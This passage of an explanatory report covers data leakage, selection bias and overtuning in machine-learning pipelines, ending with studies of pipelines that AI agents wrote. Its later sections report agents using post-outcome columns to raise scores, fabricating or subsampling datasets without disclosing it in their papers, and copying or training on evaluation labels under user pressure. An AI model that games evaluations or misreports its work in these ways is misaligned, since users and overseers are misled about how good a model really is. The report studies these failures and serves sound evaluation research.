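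*Overfitting to Predictors and External Validation* describes a 2002 reanalysis by Ambroise and McLachlan of gene studies with fewer than 100 samples and 2,000 to 7,000 predictors. Error rates had been very close to zero when the studies selected genes before cross-validation. The error was 15 to 20 percentage points higher on samples that had played no part in the selection. In the most extreme case, selecting genes first could still give zero error after Ambroise and McLachlan scrambled the labels.

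This mistake added just 0.001 to the AUC on Roth's ordinary tables, so it would matter little to a clinic with 10,000 rows and a handful of columns. On datasets with more than one feature for every ten rows, it added 0.018 on average and up to 0.10. An agent could push a 500-row spreadsheet past that ratio without anyone noticing, just by deriving about 50 extra columns from the originals.

### Brain scans

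An older experiment, *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models* (Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues, 2024), tested several leaks on data with far more features than people. It used brain scans from four large studies of children and young people. The researchers divided each brain into 268 regions and measured how closely activity in each pair of regions rose and fell together, which gave 35,778 features per person. From these they predicted age, attention problems and the score on a reasoning test.

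The table gives their results for one study, with 424 to 605 participants. The first row gives the correlation between predicted and actual values in a correct pipeline. The other rows show how much each leak changed that correlation.

| | Age | Reasoning | Attention problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct pipeline | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Features chosen on all participants | +0.03 | +0.17 | +0.47 |
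| 20% of participants duplicated | +0.04 | +0.14 | +0.28 |
| Relatives in both training and test data | 0.00 | 0.00 | +0.02 |
| Differences between scanning sites removed using all participants | −0.01 to 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.00 |
| Effects of other known variables removed using all participants | −0.02 | −0.09 | −0.06 |

The harmful leaks added more to the score when the outcome was harder to predict. Age has a strong relation to these features, so a model can learn it with or without a leak. Attention problems were unpredictable, but choosing features on all participants raised the correlation from 0.01 to 0.48. A leak will therefore mislead non-experts most when they ask an agent to predict something unpredictable. Leaks can mislead researchers too. Rosenblatt and colleagues mention a prominent 2017 paper on predicting suicidal thoughts in young people, now retracted, which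 had 254 citations when they wrote. Its model had no predictive power once other researchers removed the feature selection leak.

Relatives made little difference partly because most participants had none in the dataset. In a test restricted to twins, splitting pairs between training and test data raised the correlation by 0.04 for age and 0.02 for the other two outcomes. These increases are still much smaller than those from duplicating people.

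Choosing features on all participants inflated scores least in the largest study, which had nearly 8,000 children, because with that many people the same features stand out whichever rows the analyst leaves out. The effects of leakage were also more erratic in small samples. When Rosenblatt and colleagues drew 100 children from that study to predict reasoning, ignoring family ties changed the correlation by anything from −0.34 to +0.25. With 400 children the range was −0.12 to +0.13, and taking the median over ten different splits narrowed it to −0.02 to +0.04, so most of the variation probably came from how the data happened to be split, not from family ties.

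The sizes of these effects can't be compared with Roth's, because one study measured correlation and the other AUC, but the kinds of leakage rank in a similar order. Duplicates and feature selection with labels inflated the scores, while the adjustments that ignored the labels had little effect or lowered them. Rosenblatt and colleagues didn't test the effect of picking the best of many models.

### Rows that belong to a time or a group

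Almost all of Roth's experiments divide the rows at random in both runs. If a random split already leaks, it raises both scores, and subtracting one from the other hides the leak. To measure that leak, Roth searched for datasets with real timestamps and found 14 outside finance. On these, Roth compared random splits with *walk-forward* testing, which trains on earlier rows and tests on later ones, and kept the training sets the same size. The random split scored 0.023 higher on average, but it scored higher in only 57% of the datasets. On one credit card fraud dataset, the inflation was 0.12 with a sample of 20,000 rows and 0.013 with all 284,000. The average is therefore a poor guide to the inflation in any particular dataset.

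Leakage can inflate a score enough to reverse a comparison between models. *RainCheck* (2026) compared models that forecast rain at weather stations in Bangladesh. Under a random split, a random forest that had only calendar information reached an AUC of 0.889. Every model tested on later years scored lower, including those that also had the previous week's rainfall, which reached at most 0.879. A random split puts other stations' rainfall for the same day in the training data, so a model that has the date can in effect look up whether it rained elsewhere that day.

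*Temporal Leakage in Financial News NLP* (2026) found that random splits multiplied scores by about 1 to 6.5 compared with testing on later news, and that the most flexible models gained the most. These ratios can mislead when the score on later news is close to zero. One model's score rose 28.9-fold, but only because its score on later news was 0.001, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Random splits can also inflate scores when data has no dates but contains groups of similar examples. In *Refnd* (2026), models predicted how well peptides, short chains of amino acids, kill microbes. Under a random split, the correlation with the true values was 0.60 for a linear model and 0.66 for a neural network. Keeping similar peptides on the same side of the split lowered both correlations to about 0.51. The neural network's advantage had come from recognising peptides similar to those in its training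 data, much as the random forests' advantage in the civil war studies had come from leaked labels.

Some data have both problems. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) describes a model that predicts which lines of a program developers will remove soonest. Its score is the share of pairs of lines that it puts in the right order. Three ways of splitting the same data gave three answers:

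- 0.83 when all the lines of a file stayed together
- about 0.75 when all the lines that a developer had added in one batch stayed together
- 0.72 when the model trained on earlier data and predicted later removals

Lines added in one batch tend to have the same outcome, and splitting by file scatters them across the training and test sets. Keeping groups together therefore helps only if they are the right groups. Splitting by project gave the lowest score of all, but that score measures something different, which is how the model would do on projects it has never seen. The same distinction applies to hospitals. *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs* describes a contest to detect autism from brain scans in which the best entries reached an AUC of about 0.80 on hidden data and 0.72 on scans from a site that the organisers added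 afterwards.

Predictions for returning patients require splitting the clinic's appointments by date, but that may not be enough. *bioLeak* (2026) adds that some tasks need a gap between the training and test periods. For example, if staff want the list a week ahead, the model can't use outcomes from the week before each test appointment, because they would not be in the records yet when the list is made.

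Scaling is also a greater leakage risk here. Ghani, Walsh and Wang's *Top 10 ways your Machine Learning models may have leakage* points out that the range of a column such as age can change over time, so a scaler fitted on all the rows contains information about the later range. The agent should also test at more than one cut-off date. For the lines of code, the score ranged from 0.55 to 0.72 over five dates, depending on which projects were removing code at the time.

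## Picking the best of many models, by hand or with AutoML

Even if an agent keeps each patient on one side of the split, drops the follow-up column and learns every preprocessing step from the training rows alone, it can still report a score that is too high if it tries many models and reports the best one's validation score. That model probably scored highest partly through luck with those particular rows, and the luck won't carry over to new ones. The resulting overestimate is called *selection bias*.

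### Two hundred equally good models

Suppose the agent tries 200 models that all have a true accuracy of 80%, and scores each on 500 validation rows. The standard error of each score is then 1.8 percentage points. If the models' errors are independent, the highest score will on average be about 2.75 standard errors above the true accuracy, at roughly 85%. This overestimate comes only from picking the highest score, since no data has leaked and each score on its own is an unbiased estimate.

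At the clinic, a rule that predicts every patient will come is also 80% accurate. An agent could therefore try 200 models no better than this rule and find one that seems to beat it by five points.

The table gives the winner's expected score for other numbers of rows and models, again assuming a true accuracy of 80% and independent errors.

| Validation rows | Best of 10 | Best of 200 | Best of 1,000 |
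|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 82.8% | 84.9% | 85.8% |
| 2,000 | 81.4% | 82.5% | 82.9% |
| 10,000 | 80.6% | 81.1% | 81.3% |

The bias grows slowly with the number of models. It shrinks faster with the number of rows, halving each time the rows quadruple.

Real models' errors are correlated. The agent's 200 models learn from the same training rows, and many differ in only one setting, so they mostly get the same validation rows right. If the validation rows happen to be easy, all the scores rise together, which gives no model an advantage. Only luck that differs between models adds to selection bias. With independent errors, two models that are 80% accurate would both be right or both be wrong on 68% of the rows. If every pair instead matches in this way on 95% of the rows, the winner's expected score drops from 85% to about 82%.

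*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) measured how often two models are both right or both wrong on the same image, using 66 models built for ImageNet, a benchmark for sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. On average, two models agreed in this way on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. Models from a single automated search can be even more alike. In one such search on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten categories, the average agreement was 97.5%.

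Differences in true accuracy also reduce the bias, because a model that is clearly better than the rest doesn't need luck to win.

Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, measured selection bias in Orcetra, a small AutoML tool they had built. They had compared it with two established tools, FLAML and AutoGluon, on 513 datasets, and it came first on 57% of them. They then noticed that Orcetra scored every candidate model on the test rows and reported the highest score. Its code included a module for setting validation rows aside, but the search never used it. Orcetra also ran for a median of 120 seconds, despite a 60-second limit.

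When they fixed both faults and reran a subset of the datasets, Orcetra's share of wins fell from 59.4% to 34.3%. Picking on the test rows accounted for 4.8 points of that fall, and extra computing time explained most of the rest. The selection bias reached only 0.27 points of accuracy, about a fifth of what a standard formula for independent errors predicts. A difference that small would hardly matter to the clinic, but it can change which of two similar tools ranks first.

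Half of the 513 datasets had about 28,000 rows or more, far more than most of Roth's. That partly explains why Roth found a much larger effect from reporting the best of ten models. Roth also compared the best model with one picked at random, which is a weaker baseline than a model chosen using a separate validation set.

### A guarantee for a fixed list of models

A standard result in probability, *Hoeffding's inequality*, limits how far a score is likely to be from the truth. For one model,

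P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Here p is the model's true accuracy, p̂ is its accuracy on n validation rows, and ε (epsilon) is a chosen error size, such as 0.05 for five percentage points. P is probability, and e is the constant, about 2.718. The inequality holds for any model if the rows are independent and had no influence on the model.

For several models, the *union bound* adds up the risks. The probability that at least one of k scores is off by ε or more is at most k times the limit for a single score:

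P(|p̂ᵢ − pᵢ| ≥ ε for at least one model i) ≤ 2k·e^(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ (delta), the risk of error that the builder will accept, and solving for ε gives the margin of error:

ε = √( ln(2k/δ) / 2n )

With 200 models, 500 rows and δ = 0.05, the margin is 9.5 points, so there is at least a 95% chance that all 200 scores, including the winner's, are within 9.5 points of their true values. The margin for a single model would be 6.1 points. The margin grows slowly with the number of models, k, because k is inside a logarithm, and even 35,000 models would raise it only to 11.9 points. With 10,000 rows, the margin for 200 models is 2.1 points.

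These margins are wide because they have to cover the worst case, in which the models' errors have nothing in common. But they also assume independent rows, which the clinic doesn't have.

The guarantee also requires that nobody has used the validation scores to design the models. A search over a fixed grid of settings meets this condition, but a person or an agent who uses the scores to decide what to try next violates it. In that case, according to Mania and colleagues, the possible error grows in proportion to √(k/n) instead of √(log k / n), which is far worse when k is large.

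Combining models based on their validation scores can inflate the combined score, as an artificial example shows. Suppose 200 models answer a yes-or-no question at random, and the 500 validation rows are split evenly between the two answers. Each model gets about half the rows right, give or take two points. The agent reverses the answers of every model that scored below 50%, then lets all 200 vote. Each model now does slightly better than chance on those 500 rows, and voting combines these small advantages. The vote gets about 69% of the validation rows right, but only 50% of new ones. Picking the best of the 200 would have given about 56% on the validation rows. An AutoML tool does something similar with real models when it combines the candidates that did well on the validation rows.

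### Nested cross-validation

A separate test set avoids the problem, and with 10,000 appointments the clinic can afford one. A clinic with only 500 appointments would have a test set of perhaps 100, and the standard error of the final score would be about four points. *Nested cross-validation* gets more out of small datasets by using every row for testing once. With 200 candidate models, it works as follows:

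1. Divide the 500 rows into five outer folds of 100, keeping each patient's rows together.
2. Set one outer fold aside.
3. Cross-validate all 200 candidates on the other 400 rows, using five inner folds of 80, and pick the one with the best average.
4. Fit the winner on all 400 rows and score it on the outer fold.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each outer fold, and average the five outer scores.
6. To get a model for actual use, pick a winner once more by cross-validating on all 500 rows, and fit it to all of them.

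This procedure never scores a choice on rows that influenced it. The average score describes the whole procedure rather than one particular model, as it does when columns are chosen inside each fold. Steps 1 to 5 take 5,005 fits, compared with 1,001 for ordinary cross-validation and a final fit. If the agent adds candidates after seeing the outer score, the result is no longer fair, because the outer folds have become validation data too.

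*On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010) compared this nested procedure with a common shortcut, in which the builder tunes the model's settings once on all the data, then cross-validates with those settings fixed. The shortcut gave a lower error rate on all 13 benchmark datasets, even though the model had only two settings to tune. The median difference was 0.2 percentage points. The largest was 1.2 points, on a breast cancer dataset (26.3% with the shortcut, 27.5% with the nested procedure). Cawley and Talbot note that competing methods often differ by no more than this.

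### When more tuning makes the model worse

Nested cross-validation gives a fair score, but it doesn't prevent a bad choice of model. Picking the luckiest of 200 models does no harm if they are all equally good, but if they aren't, a lucky score can lead to picking a worse model over a better one.

Cawley and Talbot showed this with 1,000 artificial datasets of 64 rows each. They had generated the data themselves, so they could calculate each model's true error. For each dataset, they adjusted the model's settings step by step to lower the cross-validated error. On average, the true error also fell for the first 30 to 40 steps. It then slowly rose while the cross-validated error kept falling, because the settings were adapting to quirks of the 64 rows.

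The same effect appeared in real data. One model predicts a case from similar past cases, and a setting controls how quickly a past case's influence fades as it becomes less similar. The simple version of the model has one such setting for all the features, and the flexible version has one for each feature. The flexible version is identical to the simple one when all its settings are equal, so with perfect tuning it could never do worse. But the simple version had a significantly lower test error on most of the 13 datasets, and the flexible version on just one. On a heart disease dataset with 170 training rows and 13 features, the flexible version had the better cross-validation result but a test error of 22.8%, compared with 16.7% for the simple version.

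At any point in a search, the current choice is the candidate with the best validation score so far. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) defines *overtuning* as the amount by which that choice's error on new data exceeds the lowest such error among all the choices up to that point. Suppose the default settings have an error of 20% on new data, and after 40 candidates the search has found settings with an error of 16%. After 200 candidates, it has moved on to settings with a better validation score but an error of 17%. Overtuning is then one percentage point, or a quarter of the four points that the search had gained. If the final error were 21%, the search would have lost more than it had gained, which the paper calls severe overtuning.

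Overtuning differs from the *generalization gap*, which is the difference between the validation score used in the search and the score on data the search never used. A search can have a large gap without overtuning if every validation score is too high but the search still picks the best model.

Schneider and colleagues measured how often overtuning occurs by reanalysing the published records of seven large tuning studies: FCNet, LCBench, WDTB, TabZilla, TabRepo, PD1 and a study of reshuffled data splits. All seven sets of records include validation and test scores for many algorithms, datasets and settings. About 60% of the searches had no overtuning. In about 30%, overtuning eliminated at least a tenth of the possible gain. These include the roughly 10% of all searches where overtuning was severe.

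These percentages, including the 10%, leave out the 38.5% of searches that never improved on their starting point by more than 0.001 on the test data. Dividing by such a small gain would make the measure meaningless, though tuning may still have done harm in some of those searches. FCNet had almost no overtuning, while in TabRepo and the reshuffling study it affected more than half of the searches and was severe in more than 15%.

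The reshuffling study shows what makes overtuning more likely. It included 14,400 random searches of 500 candidates each, on datasets of 500, 1,000 or 5,000 rows. With other factors held constant:

- Having 5,000 rows instead of 500 lowered the odds of overtuning by 47%.
- Repeating five-fold cross-validation five times, instead of using a single split, lowered them by 38%.
- Using CatBoost, a flexible method that combines many decision trees, made the odds about five times as high as with Elastic Net, a restrained linear method.
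- Longer searches raised the odds at first, but the effect then levelled off.

The generalization gap followed a similar pattern. Using a fitted statistical model, Schneider and colleagues estimated that the accuracy gap on 500 rows with a single split is about five points for CatBoost and three for Elastic Net. With repeated cross-validation, the CatBoost gap falls to about two points. A single split leaves only 100 validation rows, and picking the best of 500 models with independent errors and the same true accuracy of 80% would produce a gap of about 12 points. The real gap is smaller, as expected for models that resemble each other, but still large enough to mislead a user.

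Stopping the search early reduced overtuning only slightly, perhaps because it can also prevent the search from finding better settings. Schneider and colleagues also cite a 2018 study by Lévesque, in which reserving extra rows for the final choice made the chosen models worse because fewer rows were left for the search. More data and repeated cross-validation are the safest remedies, but an agent can usually use only the second. A builder can at least check for overtuning afterwards. *TabBioMed* (2026), a benchmark of biomedical tables, flags each dataset where trying more than 25 configurations improved the validation score but worsened the test score.

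### Why Kaggle and ImageNet scores held up

*Patterns, predictions, and actions*, a 2021 textbook, recommends keeping the test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis, because repeated use can make the error look too low, "sometimes substantially". Despite such advice, researchers have reused the test sets of popular benchmarks for years, but two large studies from 2019 found that this did surprisingly little harm.

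*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) uses data from 120 Kaggle competitions. Kaggle divides each test set into a public and a private part. Entrants submit predictions for both but see only their public score until the competition ends, so they can adapt their models only to the public rows. A public score higher than the private score is therefore a sign of selection bias.

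In the 34 competitions that used accuracy, the average difference between public and private test scores was mostly within two points, and it was about as likely to be negative as positive. Even among the top 10% of submissions, where selection bias should be strongest, the difference was typically less than one point. Five competitions had larger differences. In one, the organisers had not divided the rows at random. Three had public or private test sets of 90 to 209 rows, and the fifth had about 4,000 test rows from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test rows as a reasonable minimum, but note that a reliable recommendation would need broader evidence.

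For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new test images for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. They considered three possible causes: adaptation to the old test set, a difference between the old and new images, and sampling error. With 10,000 new ImageNet images, sampling error could explain only about one point of the drop.

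The later, more accurate models tended to lose the least accuracy, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. If adaptation had caused the drop, the later models should have lost the most, since researchers had by then been tuning on the same test images for years. Recht and colleagues also nearly recovered the original ImageNet scores by using only the easiest of their new images. They concluded that the new images were slightly harder than the originals, even though both sets came from the same sources. A clinic could see a similar drop if next year's patients differ a little from last year's, and no safeguard against selection bias would prevent it.

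These results surprised many in the field, and *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) also calls them surprising. In newer experiments comparing methods for choosing algorithms and settings, *Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations* (2026) likewise found that validation and test results improved together, with only small gaps between them.

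Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, tested the effect of choosing models by their test scores, which is normally forbidden. They trained 36,000 models on five image, signal and language benchmarks. In each run, they trained 30 models with different settings, then picked one by validation score and one by test score. On CIFAR-10, picking by test score gained nothing in 48% of the runs, nearly always because both methods had picked the same model. On MRPC, a much smaller dataset of sentence pairs, it gained nothing in only 13%. The average gain was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs in 20 of 24 comparisons, and the ranking of the models barely changed. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that tuning on the test set is fairly benign if everyone does it and reports it openly.

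That conclusion applies more to researchers who compare models than to a clinic that wants to know how good its one model is. Selection bias only raises a score, while variation between runs can raise or lower it. Rankings are also less reliable on small datasets. Cawley and Talbot found that a shortcut then in wide use favoured one of their methods over another by a statistically significant margin on five of the 13 datasets.

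The number of rows explains most of the apparent conflict between these studies and the work on overtuning. In the accuracy group, the Kaggle competition with the most submissions had 35,247, but its public test set had 249,344 rows. For a fixed list of that many models, the union bound gives a margin of only half a percentage point. Cawley and Talbot's datasets had 140 to 1,300 training rows, and the reshuffling study used 500 to 5,000. Most of the Kaggle outliers had small test sets, which fits the same explanation.

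The number of possible answers may matter too. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) describes theoretical work showing that a test set with many categories is harder to overfit. The clinic's question has two possible answers, compared with ImageNet's 1,000 categories. In two of the seven tuning studies, Schneider and colleagues also saw more overtuning with two categories than with several.

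The clinic falls somewhere in between, with 2,000 validation rows. If the agent keeps each patient's rows together, those rows come from only about 600 people, and a patient who misses one appointment may well miss others. The rows therefore carry less information than 2,000 independent ones, though probably more than 600. For 200 equally good models with independent errors, the selection bias would be between 2.5 and 4.5 points. Real models resemble each other, so a point or two seems more likely. That is much less than the follow-up column would add, but it could be as large as the model's whole advantage over predicting that everyone will come.

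### What AutoML does, and what it leaves to the user

An established AutoML tool handles much of this. FLAML and AutoGluon, for example, choose between models by cross-validating on the training data. FLAML first tries settings that need little compute, which suits short searches. AutoGluon fits a fixed collection of strong models and then combines them by *stacking*, in which another model learns how much to rely on each of them. This combining model must be trained on predictions for rows that the first models did not train on. Otherwise, it would learn to rely on whichever model had memorised the most.

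Many people run the same AutoML code, so a fault in it is more likely to be found than one in a script that an agent writes for a single spreadsheet. Orcetra shows that AutoML tools can still have faults. Even in a sound tool, the top score in the ranking is usually a validation score and has some selection bias, so the user still needs test rows that the tool never received.

Gijsbers and colleagues (2022), in *AMLB*, compared nine AutoML tools on 71 classification tasks and 33 regression tasks, which involve predicting a number instead of a category. Their benchmark software installs each tool, allocates computing resources and runs the evaluation. It also records how quickly the finished models make predictions and how often the tools fail. According to Zhang and Zhao, the benchmark withholds the rows used for scoring from each tool, and an external timer stops any tool that exceeds its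 time limit. Each task comes with fixed data and folds, so a high rank is no evidence that a tool would detect the problem with the clinic's follow-up column.

The table lists four decisions that depend on knowledge the spreadsheet doesn't contain.

| Decision | What a tool can do unaided | What the user has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Work out whether the column holds categories or numbers | Which column to predict, and whether a late cancellation counts as a missed appointment |
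| Time order | Split the rows at random | That the model will predict future appointments, and how far ahead |
| Groups | Treat every row as a separate case | Which rows belong to the same patient, and whether the model is for new patients |
| Columns from after the outcome | Use any column that improves the score | When staff fill in each column |

Some tools accept a date or group column, but the user has to know that it matters. Automatic guesses can also be wrong. Orcetra drops columns that look like identifiers, which would probably include the clinic's patient number. The model then can't use the number, but the same patients still appear in both the training and test data, and the tool no longer has the column it would need to keep each patient's records in one set. Orcetra also treats any target with 20 or fewer distinct values as a set of categories. If the manager asked it to predict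 how many appointments a patient will miss in a year, Orcetra would treat three missed appointments and four as unrelated categories.

A better model search can't make up for missing information about the columns. It even makes target leakage more likely to affect the result, because a model that uses the follow-up column will score highest in every comparison.

Apicella and colleagues, who warn against this "push the button" use of easy tools, add that users sometimes want only to label a particular set of existing cases, such as the documents in one database, rather than predict new ones. A program can then legitimately train on those documents, as long as it doesn't have their labels. The same spreadsheet could serve either purpose, so software can't infer the goal from the data. Du and colleagues cite an earlier study that describes AutoML as a "double black box" because users can see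 neither how the model works nor how the software arrived at it.

The labels on a model's scores can also be wrong. Apicella and colleagues note that researchers often call the test set the "validation set", and Fregonara and colleagues found that the code of three well-known image models printed "test" next to scores from validation data. A manager who reads "test accuracy: 85%" should therefore ask whether anyone, or any program, used the rows behind that score to choose the model.

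## Leakage and other errors in pipelines written by agents

Finding out which mistakes agents make requires reading their scripts, but few developers publish them. Ovcharenko, Boehm and Schelter (2026), in *SEMPIPES*, report that the MLE-bench team declined to release the records of its agents' work, and that the developers of another benchmark had not answered a similar request. The researchers could find agent-written pipelines only in the public repository of CatDB, a system that generates pipelines with a language model. The repository holds scripts from CatDB and AIDE.

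### Joining the training and test data

Scripts from both systems joined the training and test rows into one table before preprocessing them. In simplified form, the pattern and its correction look like this:

```python
prep = make_pipeline(SimpleImputer(), StandardScaler())

# Joint preprocessing: the averages come from all the rows
both = pd.concat([train[features], test[features]])
both = prep.fit_transform(both)
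X_train, X_test = both[:len(train)], both[len(train):]

# Corrected: the averages come from the training rows only
X_train = prep.fit_transform(train[features])
X_test = prep.transform(test[features])
```

The first line sets up two steps that fill each gap with the column's average and then put the columns on a common scale. `fit_transform` calculates the averages and applies them, while `transform` only applies averages that the program has already calculated.

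Ovcharenko and colleagues point to three such scripts from each system, for tasks such as predicting house sales. They call their inspection "superficial (non-exhaustive)", so the six scripts show that the pattern occurs but not how often. They don't name the language model that wrote the scripts. *MLE-STAR* (2025), which presents another ML-engineering agent, describes a similar risk in model-written scripts and adds a checker for it.

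Ovcharenko and colleagues hypothesize that language models copy from Kaggle code the practice of including test rows in the averages. Kaggle entrants only have to predict the particular test rows they receive, so they lose nothing by doing this. The clinic manager, however, wants predictions for appointments that nobody has booked yet. Their explanation is plausible, but Ovcharenko and colleagues did not test it.

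Roth's experiments showed that scaling the training and test data together rarely changes a score much. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) likewise found that steps that use labels or reuse held-out rows inflate scores the most and the most consistently. Joining the training and test tables is therefore riskier when the joined table includes the label column. Kaggle withholds the test labels, which limits the damage, but the clinic's agent has all of them.

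*ML2B* (Trofimova, Shamina and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a script that shows how this can happen. GPT-4.1-mini wrote it to predict the air pressure in a ventilator at each moment of a breath. The script added the pressure column to the features and calculated new columns from it, including the pressure one and two steps earlier. The pressure isn't known when the model has to predict, so the validation data had no pressure column and the script crashed on it. If the agent had been given all the labels, as it is at the clinic, the same code could have run without an error and produced a score that was far too high.

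Roth (2026), in *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows*, attributes another error to training data. Roth writes that a language model asked to build a classifier will score it on the test set because most of the code it learned from does so. In Roth's example, a short loop fits a logistic regression and a random forest and prints the test AUC of each, which encourages the user to choose the model with the higher score. Roth, whose own software rejects such code, does not measure how often language models write it.

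### A leakage rate from 2,520 scripts

Trofimova and colleagues do report a leakage rate. ML2B consists of Kaggle competitions with task descriptions in 14 languages. They ran 15 of the competitions three times in each language with four set-ups: GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-OSS-120b inside AIDE, and GPT-OSS-120b in a simpler agent. They then checked the 2,520 submissions for leakage with a program that traces how data flows through code without running it. The program flagged fewer than 10%, and 4% (about 100 submissions) remained after they removed what they considered false alarms. They don't break this down by language model.

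The checking program flagged nearly 30% of more than 100,000 public notebooks, which are documents that combine code with its results, in *Data Leakage in Notebooks* (2022), the paper that introduced it. That doesn't mean agents are more careful than people, because ML2B places a restriction on agents that the people who wrote the notebooks didn't have. Each agent must write separate functions for training, preparing the new rows and predicting, and the training function never receives the rows that the benchmark will score, which makes joint preprocessing hard to write.

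Some of the false alarms might also matter to a user. Trofimova and colleagues dismissed the flags in 81 submissions because the flagged code was inside the training function, which has no access to the benchmark's scoring rows. But a training function can split its own rows again to calculate a validation score, and a leak there would inflate the score that an agent reports to its user. If all 81 submissions had such a leak, the rate would be about 7%.

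The program can detect overlap, preprocessing leakage and repeated use of a test set. It cannot determine when somebody filled in a column, so a script that used the clinic's follow-up column would pass.

### Columns that staff fill in too late

In *LeakBench*, Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents use columns that are complete only after the time of prediction, such as the length of a hospital stay and the procedures the patient had. The task is to predict whether the patient will die during the stay. Depending on the dataset, agents must predict this at admission or 24 hours later. All the data splits keep each patient's records together, so any leak has to come through the columns.

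The table shows how many of ten runs ended with a model that used at least one column of data from after the prediction time. The agents had no rule about timing in one condition and were told to predict at admission in the other.

| Language model | Month (2026) | No timing rule | Explicit timing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| DeepSeek-chat | August | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
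| GPT-6 Astra | September | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DeepSeek Flash | September | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Claude Fable 5.1, which Bao and colleagues tested in a chat window, did not leak in either condition. They have full logs for the September runs but not for the August ones. The result is also uncertain because, with no leaks in ten runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true leakage rate extends to 31%.

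When GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek Flash had the rule, they left out the columns that came too late, so they could evidently identify them. Without the rule, they used whatever improved the validation score. A simple search program with no language model also picked leaking columns. It adds one column at a time and keeps those that raise the score.

Nobody had told the agents when the model would make its predictions, so it would be unfair to call this disobedience. Bao and colleagues describe the unconstrained condition as a badly specified goal. A clinic manager could easily specify a goal just as badly by asking which patients will miss their appointments without saying when the prediction is needed. The September results suggest that adding one sentence to the request could prevent the error.

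Such a leak may not be obvious from the score. The diagnosis codes that Ramadan and colleagues tested gave a suspiciously high AUC, but in LeakBench the late columns hardly changed the AUC. They had a much larger effect on AUPRC, a measure that depends more on how well a model picks out a rare outcome. One leaking model's AUPRC fell from 0.45 to 0.27 when Bao and colleagues refitted the model without those columns. The team decided which columns count as late, and independent clinicians have not yet checked those decisions.

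### A ceiling made of wrong labels

An agent could also cheat more directly, by training on the test labels. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) looked for this in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two "AI scientist" systems that design experiments, run them and write a paper about the results. Both ran on their default language models, except that OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the code for The AI Scientist v2 because Anthropic had retired the original choice, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

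Luo and colleagues invented a task so that its answers could not be in any language model's training data. Each row is a sequence of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule decides whether the label is "accept" or "reject". The rule might require exactly three triangles and a red fourth symbol. The dataset had 20,000 training rows, 5,000 validation rows and 10,000 test rows.

They then secretly reversed some of the labels at random. Suppose a model applies the true rule correctly to a share *a* of the rows, and a share *q* of the test labels are reversed. The model's measured accuracy will be about

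a(1 − q) + (1 − a)q

The first term counts rows where both the model and the label are right, and the second counts rows where both are wrong and so agree. If *q* is 20%, a model that has learned the rule perfectly will score about 80%, and a worse model will score lower. The reversed labels follow no pattern, so a model can match them only by chance or if it had access to them. With 10,000 test rows, chance can change the score by about one percentage point. A score of 90% would suggest that the system had trained on the test labels.

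Each system did 20 runs. Half had 20% of the labels reversed and half had 30%, which gives ceilings of 80% and 70%. In half of the runs, the training labels were wrong too. Agent Laboratory exceeded the 70% ceiling once, with 71.0%. The AI Scientist v2 exceeded its ceiling five times, including three scores of 100%.

Luo and colleagues found an explanation other than peeking for those scores. Agent Laboratory had used only part of the data in the run that scored 71.0%. In its five runs, The AI Scientist v2 had either used part of the data or made up a dataset. A made-up dataset would not contain the reversed labels, which probably explains the perfect scores. Agent Laboratory also made up data in a run that scored 66.0%, below the ceiling. According to its logs, the aim was to speed up training or prototyping.

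Neither of the two Agent Laboratory papers disclosed this, and some of the papers by The AI Scientist v2 didn't either. A reader would have assumed that the score came from the real test set. The equivalent at the clinic would be an agent that tries out its code on 500 invented appointments to save time, then reports the accuracy on those. Luo and colleagues then tested an auditor that reads the logs and code in addition to the paper.

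The experiment found no peeking, but it could have missed a small leak. Seven of Agent Laboratory's 20 models scored below 54%, hardly better than guessing. If a leak had raised one of them from 52% to 60%, the score would still have been well below the ceiling.

Later agents have used evaluation labels when they had access to them and a user was pressing for a better score. *Chasing the Public Score* (2026) reports exploit rates of 61.0% for GPT models and 27.3% for Claude models. In about 94% of the rounds in which a GPT model exploited the evaluation, it copied the labels. The Codex models, which specialise in coding, also trained on the labels in 5.8% of such rounds, and the other GPT models did so in 21.1%.

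GPT-5.4 judged what counted as an exploit. It agreed with the majority of human raters on 197 of 214 items, and 15 of its 17 errors were exploits it missed, so the true rates may be somewhat higher. These results don't contradict Luo and colleagues', because the systems and circumstances were different. The clinic's agent would have access to the labels and would be under pressure from a manager who keeps asking for a higher score.

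### Selection that follows the test score

Both AI scientist systems let test scores influence which experiment to pursue or report, though neither trained on the test labels. In each system, a language model compares finished experiments and picks the most promising. Luo and colleagues noticed that the model had access to the test scores when making this choice.

To find out whether the scores mattered, they did the following:

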